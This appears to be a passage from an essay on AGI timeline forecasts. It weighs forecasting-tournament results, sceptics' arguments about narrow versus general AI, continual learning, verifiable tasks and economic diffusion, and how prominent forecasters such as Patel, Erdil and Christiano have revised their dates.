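The AI questions on their own are more informative. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, gives a median date for "advanced AI" of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from AI experts, though only nine experts answered. The milestone resembles Metaculus's harder question, with an Atari game in place of the model car. The experts had also given about 2.5 times as much probability, on average, to what AI achieved by 2025 than the superforecasters had. Across the four results in the table above, the evidence probably favours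 the experts by a ratio much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to the 65 or so to 1 that comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent. They're far from independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them.

That seems like enough to prefer the experts' date to the superforecasters' for a milestone defined by tests, but it doesn't carry over well to milestones defined by jobs. In a questionnaire after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% by 2070 for AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Yet a smaller group of them had given a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. Because the forecasts vary so much with the definition, knowing that a forecaster's date for a mathematics exam was three years too late gives only a rough idea of how to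 correct these numbers.

The misses on benchmarks give people good reason to move their AGI dates earlier if they chose late dates because they expected slow benchmark progress. The misses matter less for anyone whose doubts are about long-term memory, physical work or the unwritten parts of a job. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

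## Why do informed people still disagree about how close general AI is?

People who know the same evidence still forecast very different dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind still had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

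The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the view that superintelligence is near into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far better than people at almost every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim predicts both what will happen and how soon, so a person can accept where AI is heading and still doubt that it will get there soon. Some sceptics also doubt that AI is heading there.

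### Does progress on separate tasks lead to general AI?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy": treating every improvement in a program as progress along a continuous path to human-level AI, without showing that the path existed. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

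In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies about AI. The first is that progress in narrow AI is a step towards general AI. Another is that machines find the same things hard as people do. Chess is hard for people and clearing a table is easy, but the reverse has been true for machines. A machine's success at a task people find hard is therefore poor evidence that it can do the tasks they find easy.

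Deep Blue, AlphaZero and AlphaFold all fit this pattern, and the AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may too. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result amazing but compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and they relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, spent several years building. Marcus sees little use for that library in biology, business or robotics.

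The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write software and control robots. Extensive human guidance isn't always necessary either. Patel points out that an OpenAI system solved a different Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. But it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. Such broad improvement is hard to explain if developers have only been making separate advances on narrow tasks.

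The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the burden of proof now falls on anyone who says AI can't learn a particular human skill, because a developer can pay enough people to record themselves doing the task and add the recordings to the next training run. This is a plausible way to automate common work, but it doesn't refute Dreyfus, because adding skills one at a time broadens what a model can do without making it any better at jobs nobody has recorded.

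Self-improvement is a better answer, and it wasn't yet a practical possibility when Mitchell wrote. If a narrow system masters AI research, it could design a general one. Patel's forecast relies on this. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he doesn't assume that today's models are close to general.

One of Erdil's predictions would test whether AI's wider range of skills has become general ability. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online store with tens of thousands of games. No AI developer could build practice versions of them all, and many take dozens of hours to finish. If models can do this, anyone who agrees with Dreyfus should reconsider. If benchmark scores keep rising through 2027 but models still get stuck in ordinary games that teenagers finish, people who treat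 those scores as progress towards generality should trust them less.

### Do current methods lack something essential?

Other sceptics accept that language models are broad but think they lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't supply. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued that learning from text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world. In 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course, with no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

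p = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that models can't recover from a mistake proved wrong. Reasoning models and agents often notice and correct their own errors, and they now complete tasks that take people days. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Models still handle cloth and awkward objects badly, although their recent gains in robotics weaken his argument.

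Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent learns from the results of its own actions and never stops learning. Reinforcement learning on graded tasks partly addresses this objection, because the model learns from the results of its actions, but that learning ends when the company releases the model.

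Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Like Chollet's definition of intelligence, his complaint concerns how much practice a system needs. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken his claim but don't disprove it.

Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules. The Riemann proof partly supports him, because Lean is such a system. The proof also makes the gap look less serious where a suitable tool exists, because a developer can connect that tool to a model without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But most kinds of work have no equivalent of Lean yet.

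Even if Sutton or Sutskever is right, general AI could still arrive soon, because someone might find what current systems lack. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, accepts that these systems need too much data. He expects this and many of their other limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI has fully automated AI research.

Patel's change of mind depends on the same argument. His June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described continual learning as a huge bottleneck. He still thinks that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive at work, but he no longer believes that a model must be able to learn continually before it can do the research that would provide that ability.

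A sceptic can reply that finding a new way to learn is the kind of discovery AI is least likely to make. Two observations would help settle this. If an agent got better at an ordinary job over several months about as fast as a new employee does, without a new version of the model, it would have the main ability that Sutton thinks is missing. If a year or two of heavily automated research raised benchmark scores but agents were still no better at a job on their ninetieth day than on their first, Kokotajlo's expectation would look much less likely.

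### Will success on checkable problems carry over to other work?

AI progressed so quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

He also argues that Ord's objection matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a list of settled conjectures is valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company wants a training method that produces better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Working through thousands of minor ideas would therefore be worth far more to the company than to a mathematics department.

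His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, a method for passing information between distant parts of a text that also suits parallel computing. If many useful combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered, a persistent system that has read everything should find them.

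Hindsight makes this example look stronger than it is. In 2015, researchers could have combined known ideas in thousands of ways other than those that led to the transformer, and most would have failed. Someone still has to choose which combinations deserve a large experiment.

Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel's essay on X, raised a more basic problem. Before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that measures the right thing and that the AI can't cheat. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggests training a model only on texts written before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity.

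He adds that better learning methods usually help well beyond the problem that inspired them. The transformer began as a translation system and now generates images as well as text. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can filter data and generate synthetic text without expertise in another field.

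This answers Wu fairly well for pretraining. It is less convincing for the later stages of training, where developers need some way to grade a model's legal or design work. Patel's video-game measure has also been misleading once. By November the best model had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests exactly this ability, yet no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task that month.

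Some results take so long to judge that no company could train a model on them. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel in June how a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify. Riemann, for example, described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and its most famous application, general relativity, came about sixty years later.

Data from inside AI companies also give the sceptics some support. The gap Naam found between projected time horizons and OpenAI's own research tasks widened between June and October 2026, though this could be partly because researchers gave their agents harder work.

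Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a different reason to expect skills to carry over. He thinks a system could do all its training inside a data centre and still end up with abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On this view, simulated tasks may be enough to produce a system that learns quickly from real experience, so developers don't need a grader for every occupation.

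METR has already run a small version of a test that could decide between these views. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. If experts judging such designs blind a year from now find the models' work useful as often as their colleagues', that would be good evidence that skill on checkable problems carries over. If models can by then do months of checkable work but their designs are still useless, Patel should expect automated research to stall wherever it depends on judgement.

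### Will capable AI quickly change the economy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology keeps improving. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and the slow spread of new ways of working. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model may learn to read medical scans in a year, but a hospital still has to buy a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

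Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model is not by itself evidence against their view, which is mainly about what happens after a model exists.

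Narayanan applied this view to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude leads. He argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't amount to automating them, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress, let alone starts an intelligence explosion. His main evidence comes from software, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. These teams release software moderately faster, but they still need people, and it isn't clear how much users have gained. A year earlier, many people had expected this level of AI coding to bring a huge increase in the amount of software and make programmers obsolete.

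Narayanan expects the same in research. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify, and their own role becomes the necessary but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden change. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will end up with similar ideas, so each can become more productive while their field slows down.

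METR's study of Anthropic, published about six weeks later, is evidence against one step of Narayanan's argument. Heavy use of AI probably sped up progress at this one company, at least on well-specified tasks. He could answer that benchmarks are the wrong measure, because he thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

The more fundamental reply, from theahura, is that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it does, people will have no work left to do between tasks. This argument is right, but it includes no date, and most of the disagreement is about whether that will take five years or thirty.

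The argument from slow adoption also applies much better to hospitals than to AI companies. Anthropic's own researchers can use a new model without the company having to persuade a cautious customer first. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that most workplaces will take decades to change, even if general AI appears in a laboratory much sooner. In that case, economic change would be a late indicator of how close general AI is.

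Some current evidence favours them. In his interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Customers may need time to find uses for better models, though a shortage of chips could also explain the slowdown.

Anthropic's chart, which sorts research work by level of automation, offers a way to test Narayanan's prediction. The highest level, 5, was still at 0% in September. If level 4 approaches 100% and Anthropic's progress doesn't speed up much further, Narayanan will have been right about the case that most favours his opponents. If progress jumps again and companies outside the industry start to run whole departments without people to connect the tasks, the comparison with electricity will no longer fit.

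### What has changed people's minds

Several well-known people have moved their dates, mostly in the same direction:

| Person | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (early 2026) | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | AGI about three decades away (April 2025) | Median of 2040 for full automation |
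| Christiano | A hypothetical risk at some point in the future | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless companies slow down |

Patel's forecast had changed a lot even before 2026 ended. An episode of the Limitless Podcast gives his older estimate of a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. The size of Erdil's shift is less certain, because his 2025 interview with Patel was about AGI, while his latest date is for full automation, which may be harder to reach.

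New results seem to change people's views when they address the step those people doubted. Two years ago Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, with all their knowledge, didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. The mathematical results of 2026 answered that question. They had little effect on Marcus, who doubts that methods from mathematics will work in medicine or business. Mathematical results also can't refute Narayanan's claims about how slowly companies change.

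Paul Christiano has changed his predicted dates more than his theory of how AI will develop. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen.

These changes of mind are not independent. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview, which he writes pushed him further. Patel, who conducted that interview, thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with his own essay. When people who talk to each other all change their views within a few weeks, their agreement is less informative than if each had studied the evidence alone. Mowshowitz worries that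 some of them are overreacting.

Evidence can also move people the other way. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had fallen short of a very fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which METR's 50% time horizon would already have reached eight hours. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so a forecaster who stopped expecting fast progress that summer would have overreacted to a short delay.

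Erdil and Kokotajlo take opposite sides in their debate, but their views are closer than their reputations suggest. They disagree most about whether AI could improve its own software by many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives such an intelligence explosion a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, therefore includes a substantial chance of a much earlier date. If such an explosion would bring full automation before 2040, his upper figure of 20% accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points below that median. The other 30 come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, so full automation by 2040 has only about a 38% chance in those cases.

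To reach even odds of an explosion, Erdil would need evidence that is four to nine times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Most of the detailed evidence so far is from Anthropic, so an outside study that found the same acceleration at a second company might be almost that strong.
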